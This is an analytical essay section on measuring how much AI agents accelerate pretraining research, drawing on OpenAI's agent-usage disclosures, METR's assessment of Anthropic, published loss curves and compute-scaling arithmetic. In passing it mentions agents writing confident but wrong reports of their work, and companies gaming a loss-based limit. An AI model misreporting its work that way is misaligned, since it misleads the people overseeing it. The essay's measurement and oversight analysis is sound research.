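Only outcomes show that research as a whole has sped up, but they arrive late and don't show what caused the speedup. METR (2026) points out in its note on the expenditure horizon that a gain becomes visible only once a model has it, and that crediting agents with the gain requires first estimating how much people and training compute contributed.

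Companies also ask their staff how much AI speeds up their work. In May 2026 METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on such a survey, and concluded that the answers were little evidence either way. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people find it hard to judge their own speed-up.

### Which research tasks belong to pretraining

Epoch AI's list of more than sixty research tasks gives companies a common vocabulary for reporting what agents do. It has six categories, and pretraining work falls into all of them:

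| Category | Examples from pretraining |
|---|---|
| Decide | Choosing which changes get a larger test, committing to the full-scale run |
| Design | Proposing an optimiser, planning a scaling ladder |
| Build | Writing training code, kernels and data filters |
| Run | Watching the loss, restarting after faults, keeping the cluster busy |
| Analyse | Comparing proxy runs, forecasting the final loss |
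| Communicate | Reporting results and decisions |

Epoch AI considered sorting the tasks by stage of training instead, but tasks such as writing experiment code would have appeared under several stages. Its grades for how far AI automates each task therefore don't provide a score for pretraining. The "Run" category comes closest to providing one. It separates monitoring runs, which includes catching and fixing problems, from operating the hardware and keeping models available to users, and only the first two matter for pretraining.

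The step from 3 to 4 on Epoch AI's scale is the important one for research speed. At 3, a person makes the decisions and puts the AI's pieces of work together, while at 4 the AI completes most of the task from a general request and the person supervises and approves the result. A researcher can probably supervise several agents at once at grade 4, but has to stay close to each one at grade 3. By Amdahl's law, though, a higher average grade need not bring a comparable speed-up.

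### Agent hours, tokens and experiments

The most detailed account of agent use inside a company is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people had worked.

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday to 24.8 agent-hours, including the hours of subagents that other agents start. That is about the same as one agent per researcher running day and night. The figure doesn't measure how much of this time was useful. If every agent-hour were worth a researcher's hour, total labour would be 4.1 times the human labour alone. With equal weights and fixed compute, the production function would then give 1.6 times the output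 for an elasticity of 0.5 and 2.3 times for an elasticity of 2.

The median researcher used more than $600 worth of tokens a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. That is nearly a third of the $2,000 a day assumed earlier for a researcher's pay, so agents are no longer a minor expense. But OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, and it presumably produces tokens for less than it charges.

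Counting experiments comes a step closer to measuring progress. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. It rose along with the use of Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI acknowledges that its available compute also grew significantly, which could have raised the number without agents. To separate the effect of agents from that of compute, an outsider would need to know the size of the experiments and the GPU-hours available to each researcher. Knowing how many experiments led to a change in the training recipe would also help.

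OpenAI sorted the tokens that agents wrote into Epoch AI's categories. In January, most went into research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning still made up a minimal share. Tokens are a crude measure of planning, since deciding to cancel a run takes one sentence, while the code for the run may take thousands of lines. Still, the pattern is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

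The best sign of saved time in the disclosure, though a small one, is that researchers asked for less help. Several teams held office hours to help researchers fix failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Questions also declined in a main support channel, and OpenAI knows of no other channel they moved to. Agents seem to have removed a delay, but nobody has published how long it was.

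Counts of code are harder to interpret. Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to estimate from the growth in Anthropic's code how much faster its research had become. Suppose, as in the discussion of his model, that researchers spend half their time coding and half on other work that coding can't replace. If they need both in fixed proportions and waste no code, even instant coding can only double their output of code, because the other work then fills the whole day. If the company writes eight times as much code, either code is replacing some of the other work or much of the new code adds little, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

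### How often agents complete a task

OpenAI also had an agent read records of coding sessions and judge whether each task succeeded. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 at several levels of difficulty. But over the last six months of data, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

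In the same disclosure, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But it works under human direction, which takes up researchers' time.

Changes in which tasks researchers delegate can distort the trend in agents' success rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team gives its agents only two kinds of work, and they consistently succeed at 80% of run-monitoring tasks and 20% of kernel-writing tasks. If monitoring grows from 10% to 50% of the tasks, the average success rate rises from 26% to 50% although the agents are no better. Monitoring did grow at OpenAI. Better agents may also fail more often, because researchers who come to trust their agents give them harder problems. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of these distortions, since two three-hour tasks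 can differ greatly in difficulty.

The method also favours tasks that are easy to check, because it leaves out uncertain outcomes, and this excludes much of the work that calls for judgement. In addition, an agent that judges sessions may accept a confident but wrong report, such as the ones agents wrote in InnovationEval. A company could measure both problems by having researchers grade a random sample of sessions, including the uncertain ones. It could also track the agents' ability over time by giving each new model the same past tasks.

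METR chooses the tasks itself, so researchers' choices about what to delegate can't influence its results. Its time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR reports that models' research-related abilities are improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure. Epoch AI points out that the benchmarks behind the time horizon leave out much of what research involves, such as coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion for success. The time horizon is therefore better evidence of what agents could contribute than of how much they are speeding up a company's research.

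### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure research speed directly in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens.

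METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the score has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

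Including other developers' models in the analysis lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the acceleration isn't real.

Unreleased models had a large effect on the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump at the model Mythos, with no lasting change in pace, could explain the results for public models alone. Adding the internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that explanation harder to defend. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR dated these models by the day most employees could use them. This makes it possible to compare a model Anthropic kept to itself with one it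 sold.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If the company's pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the earlier part of the acceleration, in late 2025.

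Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster. Mowshowitz reports that the redactions covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck will prevent further acceleration over the next year appears without its supporting argument. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where it had relied on redacted evidence. It says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full version might not settle the question.

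Anthropic said in its public report of August 2026 that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But according to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true value could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

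None of these numbers is specific to pretraining. AECI measures finished models, so better reinforcement learning also raises it. Epoch AI linked an earlier acceleration in capabilities to the arrival of reasoning models, which used more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer.

### The fall in pretraining loss

A base model's loss doesn't reflect post-training, so it is the outcome closest to pretraining research. Companies had long kept these losses secret, but on 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published those of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki hoped companies would agree not to go below certain losses until they could understand and monitor their models better.

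The values he gave include about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

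The size of this change is less certain than the two slopes suggest. Few models came out after the break, and the test is a small set of held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. Loss on code falls when the training mixture contains more code, whether or not the model improves at anything else. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) mentions the share of code as an unglamorous choice that may still bring gains. The test set may also contain code that earlier models wrote, which could be easier for later models to predict.

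Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new tokeniser has a larger vocabulary, so its tokens tend to be longer and harder to predict. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the chart understates the progress made before 2025 and exaggerates the later change of pace. The new tokeniser would not explain why the loss fell so quickly in 2026, long after the switch.

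The chart places most models by release date, so a company that shortens the wait between training a model and releasing it will appear to speed up, even if its research continues at the same pace. The date on which pretraining ended would be a better choice.

Anthropic replied within two weeks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss curve, which also falls over time. Each company tests on its own code, so readers can compare the slopes but not the levels, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it alone as a limit, partly because it misses reinforcement learning. These figures for OpenAI's models illustrate the problem:

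| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had by far the lowest loss of the four models but scored below o1 and o3, which had more reinforcement learning. From GPT-4o to o3, capability rose by 22 points while loss barely changed. METR's doubling at Anthropic could therefore have happened without any acceleration in pretraining, and a faster fall in loss may not improve capability immediately.

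Loss would also become a less reliable record if companies used it as a limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, by Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, supports Pachocki's idea as one measure among several but warns that companies could game it. A model that never writes the letter Z would have an infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Subtler tricks, such as an unusual tokeniser or training objective, would be harder to recognise, so auditors would have to read the training code and data.

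Larsen and colleagues also expect a limit to leave companies with a stock of better methods they have found but not used. The published loss curve could then stay flat even while agents were adding to that stock faster than ever.

### Separating compute, data, people and agents

A full-scale run can reach a lower loss because it used more compute, better text or a better method. Agents may have helped improve the text and the method, but people did too. OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in February 2026, and the research behind those models must have been done earlier. At the start of that year, the company's median researcher used agents only modestly, and until June agents ran for fewer hours than people worked. A few heavy users may have made a difference before then, but agents are unlikely to be the main cause of the faster fall. They could have contributed much more to later models.

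To see how much more compute could explain, it helps to convert the loss into compute. With E again as the loss that no model can remove, the scaling law for balanced growth of model and data gives

increase in compute = ((old loss − E) / (new loss − E))^(1/0.18)

The exponent 0.18 comes from the refitted law for ordinary text and may differ for code. Pachocki expects models to reach 0.68 to 0.70, so E is presumably below that, but nobody outside the company knows its value. The answer for the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 depends heavily on it:

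| Assumed value of E | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 7 times |
| 0.50 | 13 times |
| 0.60 | 39 times |
| 0.65 | 119 times |

A company could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing the FLOP of each run and retraining an old recipe at several sizes to find E and the exponent. If the result was a 39-fold gain in effective compute and the newer run had used ten times as many FLOP, better data and methods would have supplied a compute multiplier of 3.9. Raschka has asked OpenAI for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

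Most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many used far less, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That limit is less than a ninth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration. Without FLOP figures for each model, outsiders can't calculate how much of the improvement came from larger training runs.

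A team can separate the effects of new data and new methods by swapping parts of the training recipe. It trains small models with the old method on the new data, with the new method on the old data, and with both new. Comparing all three with the old recipe gives a multiplier for each change and for the combination. The product of the separate multipliers often won't equal the combined multiplier, as Gundlach and colleagues found, so the experiment gives a range for each cause instead of an exact share.

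Research compute is a separate complication, because more experiments can find better methods even if the final run is no larger. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's 80% ignores this. In the model he uses, software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour and research compute both double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If agents supplied 80% of labour's contribution, they would account for 44% of the total gain, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that their share is under half. His argument assumes that Anthropic expanded its research compute in step with its agents, which he considers likely because faster researchers make extra GPUs more valuable. In that case, agents would also have contributed indirectly to the expansion, but the company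 still had to pay for the GPUs.

This disagreement bears on how much compute limits research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reasons that if more labour doubled research speed, that rules out the strongest claims that compute holds research back. This follows only if compute didn't grow with the labour. If Tadepalli is right, the doubling is much weaker evidence of what agents could do with a fixed number of GPUs. Davidson also thinks a shortage of compute could still slow research later.

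Dividing the credit between people and agents is the hardest part, because most changes involve both. A researcher may have an idea, an agent may code it and run twenty tests, and the researcher may then notice that only one result matters. Dividing credit by who wrote the code would give the agent nearly all of it. A more useful measure is how much later the change would have reached the full-scale run without the agent.

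A company could measure whether AI agents speed up its pretraining research by logging every proposed change, including the ones that failed. Each entry would give the dates of the proposal, the first test and the final decision, along with the GPU-hours, the agent's tokens and the researcher's hours. It would also record who proposed the change, who chose to continue with it, and the compute multiplier measured at the largest size tested. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much research AI performs and how the company allocates its compute. Those totals would help, but they don't connect an agent's work to a particular improvement.

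Even a complete log only records what happened with agents. To estimate what would have happened without them, the company could limit the agents' token budget on a random selection of proposals while giving every proposal the same GPU budget. Researchers would probably find ways around the limit. When OpenAI tightened security around its Astra models in August, the number of GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59% in a week, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. A trial would therefore have to track where the researchers' time and the unused tokens went, because a slowdown in one project could hide a speed-up in another.
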